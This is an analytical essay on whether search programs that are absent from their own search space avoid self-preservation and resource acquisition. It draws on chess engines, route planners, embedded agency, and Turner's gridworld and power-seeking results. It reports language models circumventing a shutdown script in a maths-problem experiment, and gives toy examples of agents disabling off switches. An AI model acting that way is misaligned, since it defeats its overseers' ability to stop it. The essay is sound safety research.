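# Search programs absent from their own search space, and whether that makes them safe

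## Search programs, states and instrumental behaviour

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by working through possible continuations of a game and comparing the positions they lead to. Stockfish 18, a free engine developed by volunteers, is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and on the fastest machines it can search more than 500 million positions a second. If someone is about to unplug the computer in the middle of a game, the engine plays the same move it would have played otherwise. It does not copy itself to another machine or pick a move that might persuade the person to wait.

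In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) used a chess robot to illustrate how he expected sufficiently powerful systems to behave. Unless its designers took great care, he argued, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Being off would be a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, because it could not play chess. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, replied that this behaviour is impossible by definition, because a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space its designers gave it, which is the game of chess. The post concedes that Omohundro's tactics may well appear if the designers add actions from outside chess, but says that nobody should then be surprised.

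That reply conflates two properties, self-exclusion and domain closure. The searcher is the program that generates and compares candidate plans, together with the hardware it runs on. Its search space is the set of states and moves it can represent and compare. Self-exclusion means that no state in the search space represents or depends on the searcher, its operators or its shutdown. Domain closure means that every move leads from one state of a fixed, limited domain to another, and no state describes anything outside that domain. A chess engine has both properties, so watching it play on while someone pulls the plug cannot show which one explains why it ignores the plug. The difference matters for more ambitious programs, such as a shipping company's planner, which might represent ports, prices and people all over the world but not the computer it runs on.

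### States, moves and evaluation

According to *3.2 State Spaces*, part of an online textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth at artint.info, a state contains all the information needed to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the goal holds. A search problem adds a starting state, the actions available in each state, and a transition rule, which is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal state, and another criterion may rank some solutions above others.

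In chess the state is a position. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) lists what a position has to record: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects one kind of pawn capture), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which affects draws). The rules of chess are the transition rule. In principle a machine could follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines and calculated that a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

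So the search has to stop early and estimate. Shannon's estimate, the evaluation function, begins with a count of material:

f(P) = Σ vₓ(wₓ − bₓ) + …

The sum runs over the kinds of piece. For each kind x, wₓ and bₓ are the numbers of such pieces that White and Black have in position P, and vₓ is the value of one: 200 points for a king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. The king's value is set high so that losing it outweighs everything else on the board. Smaller terms adjust for weak pawns and for the number of legal moves each side has.

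Suppose material is equal and White can either capture a pawn defended by another pawn, using the queen, or make a quiet rook move after which Black can win nothing. A program that looks one move ahead and counts material scores the capture at +1 and the rook move at 0, so it captures. A program that looks one move further finds that Black's recapture takes the queen and brings the score to 1 − 9 = −8. The rook move still scores 0 after Black's best reply, so this program plays it. In general, White chooses the move i that maximises the minimum, over Black's replies j, of f(Pᵢⱼ), the score of the position after both moves. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, each with three replies. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Deeper searches continue to alternate between maximum and minimum.

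Nothing in this procedure refers to the machine. Commands to the machine arrive separately. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* specifies a text protocol that connects engines to the programs that display the board. The command "position" sets up the board, "go" starts the calculation, "stop" ends it and calls for the best move found so far, and "quit" ends the program. The engine must be able to read commands even while it calculates, so it responds to its off switch. But "quit" is not a chess move, and the search never compares lines of play where the command arrives with lines where it does not.

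Other search programs have different states. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. According to *HordeSat* (2015), most complete solvers search depth-first through partial assignments of true and false to the formula's variables. The solver sets a variable, works out which other values that forces, and backs up when it hits a contradiction, adding a new clause that rules out the same mistake later. A route planner searches a road map, which Bast, Delling and colleagues model in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) as a graph whose arcs have lengths. The task is to find the shortest path from a source to a target. Current events can enter such a graph, but in the model of *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) they do so only as travel times. Each stretch of road has one travel time for free-flowing traffic and another for present conditions, and a closed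 road is a stretch with a very high travel time.

The designer chooses what goes into the state, and that choice limits what any plan can deal with. The textbook gives the example of a delivery robot whose state records the robot's location and the parcels but omits the battery level. It notes that leaving a detail out implies that the detail is irrelevant to the problem. If the battery runs down in practice, no amount of searching will produce a trip to the charger. Another example, which could use the same search algorithm, is a video game on a grid whose state includes fuel. Each step burns one unit, an empty tank means no further moves, and a station refills the tank to 20. A search through that space will find detours to the station whenever the coins are too far away to collect on one tank.

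### Instrumental behaviour

The detour for fuel is instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour chosen because it helps to reach a further goal. A chess program also behaves instrumentally when it avoids giving up its queen for a pawn. It needs no rule about keeping queens, because positions without a queen tend to score badly a few moves later. Within the game, then, an engine constantly protects pieces and gathers material.

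Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of the general idea, which it calls the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources. Arguments about search programs rely mostly on self-preservation and resource acquisition, and the reasons for expecting each are different.

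An agent with a goal about the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because if it still exists later, it can often act then to achieve the goal. Bostrom adds that the survival of a particular body or installation may matter little to software that can copy itself exactly.

Agents may seek resources because matter, energy and time can serve almost any goal. Bostrom observes that even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made them, provided that doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about.

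*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the arguments for self-preservation and resource acquisition the same form. If the goal is good chess and being off means no chess, the player should try to stay on. If the goal is good chess and more resources mean better chess, the player should try to get more resources. The premise that being off means no chess is about the player. The premise about resources is too if the resource is computing power, which helps because the player runs on it. Steel, however, helps to build a bridge whoever plans it, and a planner can work out that a project needs more steel without representing itself at all. A system that leaves itself out of its model could therefore seek resources without trying to preserve itself, so evidence that it lacks one of these drives is weak evidence that it lacks the other.

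*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents are likely to go after those things. Thorstad doubts that the second follows from the first, mainly because agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he still would not rob a bank. The unplugged engine shows a different reason the inference can fail. Staying plugged in would help it win, and it has no scruples against trying, but keeping the power on is not among the options it compares.

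Bostrom's thesis allows for such cases. An agent has to recognise an instrumental value to act on it, and he expects recognition to become more likely as intelligence grows. He uses "intelligence" to mean general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Stockfish has enormous skill of this kind, but only in chess, so the fact that it does nothing to protect its power supply is not a counterexample to the thesis. It does show that strength at search alone is not enough to produce self-protection.

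*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the corresponding argument about off switches in three steps. Self-preservation would help with a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it, and are therefore likely to avoid shutdown. The second step fails for the engine, which is not likely to pursue self-preservation even though it would help with the engine's goal.

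Some language models behaved very differently in an experiment that Thorstad reviews. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and continued to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to carry out the shutdown, which makes it doubtful that the models had any settled aim of staying on. Whatever their aims, the shutdown was part of the problem given to these models. It was described in the same text as the maths, and they could take actions that affected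 it, whereas a chess engine never gets such a description.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Most of the theory of rational choice leaves the decision-maker out of the world it models, a practice much older than the worry about off switches. Cartesian separation means modelling an agent as outside its environment and connected to it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it acts on, and that world can change it.

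Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the contrast through two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He plays well by choosing the button presses that lead to the most reward. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain.

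Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her, so she lacks the advantages Alexei has in his game. Alexei has well-defined channels for input and output, but the boundary between Emmy and her world is blurred, and that world might even contain copies of her. She is smaller than her world and cannot store a full model of it, whereas Alexei is bigger than his game and can model it in every detail. She can also reason about herself and improve herself, so she has to worry about whether an improvement will damage her goals, while Alexei can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible. Unlike Alexei, who is made of different stuff from his game, Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and other things can move or break those parts. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and use AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, as their formal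 model of him.

Even choosing is hard to define for Emmy. Alexei can work out what the game would do for each button he might press, but Emmy's action is part of the world she is modelling, and if she knows herself well enough she may already know what it will be. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. An agent certain that it will take the ten gives probability zero to taking the five, so the usual formula for the consequences of taking the five divides zero by zero.

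Later work has made parts of this contrast precise. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) constructs an agent whose inputs, outputs and memory are all parts of the environment's state, so the environment's dynamics carry out the agent's computation. The agent's number of internal states then limits what it can do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) compares an agent that has beliefs about environments, which respond to its actions, to one that has beliefs about whole universes, which also generate its actions. The two agents can make different predictions even when the first agent's beliefs are derived from the second's, because the second agent treats its own past actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

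Embedding can also be partial. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats an agent as being in the world when its sensors, actuators and policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) are part of the environment's state. Agents that learn inside a simulation meet this condition to a slight degree, because events in the simulation change their parameters but usually can't change their architecture or their set of basic actions.

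A chess engine's search treats chess as Alexei treats his game, as something separate from the player. This is accurate for chess, since no sequence of legal moves can rewire a processor. But the computer running the engine is part of the physical world, as Emmy is part of hers, and someone can unplug it. The engine's separation from the game it models therefore doesn't protect the computer.

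## What a search program leaves out about itself

Few programs are absent from their own search space in every respect, because a program has several parts and its designer can leave out some and include others. Five things can be missing:

- the hardware, meaning the processor, memory and power supply
- the running computation, such as how long the search has taken and how many states it has examined
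- the output and its effects, meaning that an answer appears somewhere and that people may act on it
- the operators and the off switch
- later runs of the same program, such as tomorrow's search or a successor trained on today's results

A searcher has self-exclusion in the full sense if no state in its search space represents any of these or depends on them. "Depends" here refers to what the search predicts. If a route planner caused a jam yesterday that changed the travel time on today's map, that history alone does not make the travel time depend on the planner. It would depend on the planner if the search predicted different travel times for different pieces of advice it was comparing.

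### One stored chess position

Suppose White opens a chess game by moving a pawn to e4, and Black replies with a pawn to e6. White advances the pawn to e5, and Black moves the queen's pawn two squares to d5, beside it. It is White's turn. The 2025 source code of Stockfish shows what the engine stores at this point.

| Stored item | Value here | Why the engine needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces and their squares | 16 white, 16 black | Fixes the possible moves and most of the evaluation |
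| Side to move | White | Players alternate |
| Castling rights | Both players, both directions | No king or rook has moved |
| En passant square | d6 | White's pawn may capture the pawn that has just passed it |
| Half-moves since the last capture or pawn move | 0 | The game is a draw at 100 |
| Half-moves played | 4 | Gives the stage of the game |
| Repetition history | No earlier occurrence | Repeated positions can end the game in a draw |

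The remaining items mostly save work. They include numbers that identify a position quickly, lists of pieces that give check, and a link to the previous position so that the search can take a move back. One counter, which exists only because of a search technique, records how many half-moves ago the line under examination included a "null move". A null move is a pass, which the rules forbid but the search tries as a test. Even this counter describes an imagined line of play, not the computer.

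White has 30 legal moves. Capturing en passant puts the white pawn on d6, removes the black pawn from d5, clears the en passant square and gives Black the move. Bringing out a knight instead raises the draw counter to 1 and clears the en passant square, so White loses the chance to make that capture. Each of the 30 moves changes only items in the table.

"White" represents a side in the game, not the engine, even though the engine will play White's moves. The same search function scores both sides, reversing the sign at each level, and it works identically when someone uses the engine to analyse a game between two other people. In practice, later runs of the engine will choose White's later moves. The search scores positions as if White will make the best move in the tree, and it has no state in which the next run is shorter than expected or never happens.

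A designer would have to add to the state, the moves and the evaluation before "prevent the unplugging" could become a candidate plan. Suppose the designer adds an entry to the state for whether the computer has power, and a rule that a bystander has a 50% chance of pulling the plug before White's next turn, whatever White plays. The search now represents its shutdown but has no way to affect the bystander. At most it would favour an immediate checkmate over a slower one. So the designer also adds a move that lets the program display a message along with its chess move, asking the bystander to wait. The message lowers the chance of unplugging to 10%.

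Whether the program displays the message then depends on the evaluation. In this example, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and White's position is worth 0.9 if the game continues. The probability of keeping power is 0.5 if the program stays silent and 0.9 if it displays the message. An evaluation based only on the board gives 0.9 with or without power, so the message gains nothing. If an unplugged game counts as a loss, silence is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the message is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the program displays it. If an unplugged game instead counts as a draw and White's position is worth only 0.2, silence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the message is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, so the program stays silent because an interruption would improve its result.

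### Absent, described or identified

The designer of that altered program manually linked the message to the program's own plug. A program that builds its world model from data might describe the computer it runs on without any such link. Self-representation therefore has three grades: the world model can leave the searcher out, describe it like any other object, or identify it as the searcher.

A hypothetical delivery planner runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, a setting borrowed from *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which proposes an AI system with no concept of itself. The planner takes in news reports, including one that the operators will switch off the supercomputer on Friday.

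If the planner's world model covers only roads, lorries and parcels, the report has no effect on any plan.

If the world model describes computers too, the planner records that a certain machine in Mexico will lose power on Friday, just as it would record a warehouse closing. It can work out that the building will use less electricity. But it will still produce plans that call for a new schedule on Saturday, without indicating that anything will prevent one. The planner might still try to keep the machine running if its model included the fact that the machine supplies weather forecasts the lorries need, just as it would protect a bridge they need.

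If the planner identifies the machine as itself, its predictions about the machine change with the option it is evaluating. When it evaluates sending a lorry north, it predicts that the machine in Mexico will print an instruction to go north. When it evaluates a plan that needs rescheduling on Saturday, it predicts that the rescheduling will not happen.

The difference can be stated in probabilities. Let M be the machine and let a and b be two options. Write P(M prints a | a) for the probability that the model gives to M printing a while the search evaluates option a. For a planner that merely describes M,

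P(M prints a | a) = P(M prints a | b).

The planner may forecast M's output well, as it might forecast a competitor's, but it makes the same forecast for every option. For a planner that identifies M, the left side is close to 1 and the right side is close to 0. This does not depend on the planner using the word "I". A database could label M "this planner" and the search could still make the same prediction about M for every option.

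The grades apply separately to each of the five parts. A program may identify its output as its own while its world model leaves out its hardware entirely.

### An engine's clock

Chess engines usually play against a clock, and running out of time loses the game. Stockfish therefore keeps track of its own computation, but outside the stored position. Before each search, a separate routine sets a target and a limit for the thinking time, based on the time left, the seconds added after each move, the number of half-moves played and an allowance for communication delay.

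In the position above, White has three minutes left, with 1.8 seconds added per move and a delay allowance of 10 milliseconds. The routine adds the extra time due over about the next 50 moves, for a total of about 269 seconds. It gives 2.7% of this to the current move, a target of about 7.4 seconds, and sets the limit at about 49 seconds. During the search, Stockfish lengthens the target if the score is falling or the best move keeps changing, and shortens it if the same move has remained the best for a while. If White has only one legal move, the target is at most half a second.

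The program has accurate information about its running computation and responds to it, but the search space contains none of this information. The positions it searches don't include the time left on the clock, so the search cannot favour a simple position for being quick to play, as a person short of time might. Stockfish's developers compared ways of spending the time and settled on a formula. The program applies that formula without predicting what would happen under another one, although saving time for later moves looks like instrumental behaviour because it helps the engine win.

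One line of the code comes closer to breaking self-exclusion, because it makes the score of a draw depend very slightly on how much work the engine has done. When the search reaches a draw, it adds or subtracts one of the engine's smallest scoring units, depending on a binary digit in the count of positions searched so far. The developers explain in a comment that this noise helps the search deal with repeated positions. The engine also keeps tables of how far its quick evaluations have differed from the results of deeper search, and uses them to correct later evaluations.

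In both cases, information about the running computation affects the scores, but no state represents that computation. The search cannot predict which move would bring the counter to a favourable value, so it cannot steer towards one.

### Computation as a choice

Deciding how long to think can be a search problem. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated search steps as decisions, like actions in the world. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. A search step is valuable if it might lead the program to a better move. Their program for the board game Othello estimated the benefit of each available step, subtracted a penalty for the time it would take, and carried out the step with the highest result. When no step's benefit exceeded its penalty, the program made its move.

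The method can greatly reduce the number of positions a program examines. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell tested a refined version against a standard search with the same evaluation function. Against an opponent that looked two half-moves ahead, each side won 8 games, and the new program examined 9,280 positions to the opponent's 44,866. Against an opponent that looked six half-moves ahead, it won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions to the opponent's roughly 4.6 million. Eight games provide little evidence of which program plays better, but the 60-fold difference in positions examined is too large to be due to chance.

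Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, wrote the problem out in full. A state is the list of results from the computations done so far. The actions are to run one more computation, at a cost c, or to stop and act. The value of a policy is

V = E[maxᵢ μᵢ − cN],

where N is the number of computations it runs, μᵢ is the estimated value of move i when it stops, and E is the average over the possible results.

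For example, suppose a safe move wins half the time, and the program knows nothing about a second move, so it treats every winning rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If it stops now, its expected winning rate is 0.5. One simulated game with the second move has an even chance of success. If the simulation succeeds, the estimate for that move rises to 2/3 and the program plays it. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the program plays the safe move. The expected winning rate after one simulation is therefore ½ × 2/3 + ½ × ½, or about 0.583, a gain of 0.083. The simulation is worth running if the penalty for running it is 0.01, but not if the penalty is 0.10. With a penalty of 0.01 per simulation, the best policy runs at most 22 simulations, according to a theorem that Hay and colleagues prove for this kind of case.

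Here the search space includes the running computation, and the program's choices determine what happens to that computation, so the program identifies it in the sense defined above. The search space leaves out the hardware, the operators, the off switch and later runs. The program does behave instrumentally, since it computes only to improve its choice of move. But it has no tendency to keep going, and Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy stops with probability one. A designer can put a deadline into the state by recording the time used. The program would then take the deadline into account when choosing its remaining computations, but no action would let it move the deadline.

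A small addition would lead the program to acquire resources. Suppose each simulation costs 0.10, so the program stops at once with an expected result of 0.5. The designer then adds an action that rents a faster machine, on which each simulation costs 0.01. Running just one simulation there gives 0.583 − 0.01 = 0.573, so the program would rent the machine at any price below 0.073. It would buy computing power even though no state in its search space includes its operators or its off switch, and the only thing it represents about the hardware is the cost of a simulation.

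Thinking can also have physical effects. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues describe a drone that gravity pulls down while its planner computes. The planner must either spend effort to stay in place or accept that the drone will have moved by the time the plan is ready. A drone that hovered to gain thinking time would be acting instrumentally in the physical world, and it would do so because its planner represents how long its own computation takes.

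### A route planner that changes the traffic

The search space of an ordinary route planner contains roads and travel times but not the drivers who will follow its advice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. The navigation system recommends a small country road, which stops being the fastest way home once everyone takes it.

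Suppose 4,000 cars leave, the main road takes 30 minutes, and the country road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 100 cars on it. If the system forecasts 10 minutes for the country road, everyone takes it and the trip takes 50. If the system corrects its forecast to 50 the next night, nobody takes the country road, which would then take 10 minutes. Correcting the forecast each night makes it alternate between 10 and 50 forever. A forecast of 30 gives drivers no reason to prefer either road, and if they split evenly, the country road does take 30 minutes.

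*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls forecasts like this "performative" because they influence what they predict. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining reaches such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that the world responds smoothly to changes in the forecast. The concert crowd does not respond smoothly, because it switches roads all at once.

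A performatively optimal model is the one with the smallest error after the world has responded to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues show that such a model need not be stable, and that finding one generally requires working out how the world would respond to every possible model. Retraining towards stability needs only fresh data, and no part of the system has to represent its influence on drivers. A search for the optimum, however, compares forecasts partly by the traffic they would cause, so it can favour a forecast because that forecast would make traffic easier to predict.

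Real planners can have large effects that they do not represent. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. When every driver followed the advice, cars used 4% to 14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody did. In heavy traffic in Rome, widespread use of one service raised carbon dioxide emissions by up to 9%. Because the companies do not publish their algorithms, the simulation assumed that each service finds the best route for each request separately. It also requested routes for future dates, so the advice reflected typical traffic and could not react to the jams it caused.

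A live service would react, but reacting can cause other problems. In Bianchin and Pasqualetti's mathematical model (*Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, 2020), drivers who follow apps switch back and forth between highways to avoid congestion. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) attributes similar swings to delays in the traffic data, and finds that having fewer drivers follow the recommendations can prevent the swings.

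Such a planner's recommendations change the traffic on the roads, which then affects its later runs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the same happens when developers retrain traffic forecasting models, because the new models learn from data that earlier ones influenced. This loop alone does not lead to instrumental behaviour. The planner never recommends a route because of the jam the recommendation will cause or the data it will generate, since it compares neither.

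A designer can include the program's output in the search space, and there are good practical reasons to do so. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for evacuations in which people may ignore the advice and take a road they know. The planner's state records the time, the people waiting, the cars on the road, estimates of road conditions and of how readily people comply, and how well recent recommendations have turned out. In simulations on a highway network from eastern Massachusetts, it did better than planners that considered only the current period, even when those planners were given the true compliance figures.

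This planner can act instrumentally in two ways that the ordinary one cannot. First, it can be worth recommending an unusual route partly to find out whether people follow advice, since a recommendation that matches their habits gives no information about that. Second, the planner can protect the credibility of its guidance, which Guo and colleagues describe as "a resource that the planner builds or spends". A diversion that turns out slower than the familiar road can make people less willing to follow the next one, so the planner can hold back a doubtful diversion early on to have more people listen later.

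The planner identifies its output and gathers a resource that belongs to it, while its state doesn't include the computer, the emergency manager or the off switch. Good advice probably makes the manager less likely to turn the planner off, but that doesn't affect which routes the planner chooses.

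## A closed domain is not the same as an absent searcher

The evacuation planner works in a closed domain because its states describe only one road network and the people leaving on it. But the planner's own output is part of that domain, so a domain can be closed and still include the searcher.

A closed domain needs a limit on what its states describe, as well as moves that lead from one of its states to another. Almost any model has such moves, even a model of the entire universe, because a transition rule always turns one state into another. The limit keeps things out of the domain, and the designer decides where it falls. A domain with only a robot, a switch and 25 squares is very small, but the robot may be the one the searcher controls.

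Closure and self-exclusion therefore combine in four ways:

| | Closed domain | Open domain |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher absent | Chess engine | AIXI |
| Searcher present | Gridworld agent with an off button | Language-model agent |

A gridworld is a simple game on a grid of squares that researchers use to test how agents behave. AIXI, the idealised agent, considers every world a computer could simulate, but always as something outside itself. A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions such as running commands. It can read about almost anything, including its own shutdown.

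Chess engines and language-model agents differ both in whether their domain is closed and in whether the searcher is part of it, so comparing their reactions to shutdown cannot show which property matters. A better test keeps the domain closed and changes only whether it includes the searcher's shutdown.

### An off button inside the grid

Suppose an agent on a grid is four steps from a goal worth 1. Each step multiplies the value of the goal by 0.9, because later rewards count for less. On the way, an operator halts the agent with probability 0.5, leaving it with nothing. A detour that adds two steps takes the agent over a button that disables the halt.

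If the searcher's model includes the halt, the two plans are worth

straight: 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328
detour: 0.9⁶ = 0.531

and the agent takes the detour. If the model leaves the halt out, the button is just another square. The plans are then worth

straight: 0.9⁴ = 0.656
detour: 0.9⁶ = 0.531

and the agent goes straight. The domain is closed both times, and the goal and the available moves are the same. Only the presence of the halt in the model has changed.

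A detour of k extra steps is worthwhile if 0.9ᵏ is greater than the chance of getting through without it. A two-step detour is worthwhile when the probability of a halt is above 19%. At 50%, the agent would take a detour of up to six steps.

Including the halt does not always lead the agent to avoid it, because the score matters too. If a halt had its own value h, going straight would be worth 0.328 + 0.5h, which is more than the detour is worth once h exceeds about 0.407. If h exceeded 0.656, an immediate halt would be worth more than walking to the goal without interruption, and the agent would have a reason to cause one. Between those values, the agent would neither take the detour to avoid a halt nor try to cause one.

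In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) tested several agents in a similar gridworld called Correction. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends before it can get there unless it disables an off switch within the first two steps. Turner counts disabling the switch as a harmful side effect, but the agent's reward does not penalize it. A Q-learning agent, which learned by trial and error, disabled the switch. So did some planners that had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead.

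Turner's remedy, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, compared with doing nothing. The experiment used 30 such goals, all random. Disabling the switch greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve nearly all of them, since an agent that is off can achieve none. A planner with this penalty left the switch alone and was shut down. A planner penalised only for losing ability disabled the switch, because staying on increased its ability.

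A version that learned without a model also disabled the switch, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable it. Turner illustrates the problem with a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. At the experiment's discount of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 250 and waiting a step has a value of 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down.

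The switch in Correction stops a piece on a grid, not the computer running the program, so disabling the switch does not help keep the computer on. Of the parts listed earlier, the model includes an off switch for the program's moves but leaves out the hardware. That is enough to produce shutdown avoidance inside the grid, and the grid's narrow limits do not prevent it.

### Why most goals favour staying on

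The off-button example involves one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) considers all the goals an agent might have in the same environment.

The environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function, which represents the goal, assigns a number to each state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The result on shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the states where the agent ends up, not on the rewards it collects on the way there.

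Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning every action taken there leads straight back to it. Other states may also allow the agent to stay in them, but it can leave.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start with any one function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whatever the starting function, at least as many rearrangements support it as contradict it.

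Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in room A, B or C, and can stay in any of the rooms indefinitely. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and being off has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, an optimal policy avoids shutdown. With n rooms and no ties, shutdown is best in 1 of every n + 1 orders.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Take any arrangement in which being off has the highest reward, and swap that reward with room A's. Room A now has the highest reward. Each arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favours room A, and swapping with room B instead gives it a second counterpart that favours room B. So arrangements that favour shutdown are in the minority.

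The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. It requires that swapping certain pairs of states turn every outcome in the first set into an outcome in the second, so that the second set contains a copy of the first. Neither set may share states with the agent's remaining worthwhile outcomes. Under these conditions, at least as many rearrangements make it optimal to end up in the second set as in the first. Shutdown meets the conditions easily, because it consists of staying in one state forever, and staying in any other single state is a copy of that. More complicated comparisons can fail to meet them, for instance if the environment is random in an irregular way.

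This result concerns only where an agent ends up. A robot may cross the middle of a room on its way to somewhere else. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere must never enter it.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, which is as closed a domain as chess. In their example, a ghost is about to catch the player from one side. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

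The paper defines power, the term in its title, as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. But the action that leads to more power is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an action leading to a power of 3/4 is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

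The theorem applies to shutdown only if the model includes a shutdown state. In chess, if the environment includes the opponent's replies, the terminal states are finished games. The theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, steering towards a given final position is not optimal if several others are reachable. It implies nothing about unplugging, because no position represents an unplugged computer.

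The state also has to be in the searcher's own model. An outside observer could write down a model of the off-button example that includes the halt, and correctly conclude that the optimal policy takes the detour. A searcher whose model lacks the halt would still go straight and collect only 0.328 on average.

An agent does not need to represent shutdown to acquire resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled an agent that stands outside a universe divided into regions. In their toy version, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region, and one region has no weight. If that region has ten bits, and the other regions start with at least ten 0s between them, every optimal plan burns at least nine of those ten bits.

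The model tracks the agent's energy, but it does not represent the machinery that does the planning, and nothing that happens in any region can damage that machinery. Modeling the agent's death would require an extra rule, such as one that removes all the agent's useful actions once certain regions reach certain states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such additions "somewhat ad hoc". Even without one, the agent in this closed domain strips a region bare.

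### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad does not dispute the proof by Turner and colleagues, but he denies that it supports the fears often based on it. He argues against the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

He argues that the theorem addresses the wrong step in the argument for that claim. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people could not stop a system that was trying to take over, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. And power in their sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, which would be equally useful to an agent that wanted to save whales. This is a good objection to the larger claim, but it does not affect the narrower claim that an agent may avoid shutdown if its model includes shutdown.

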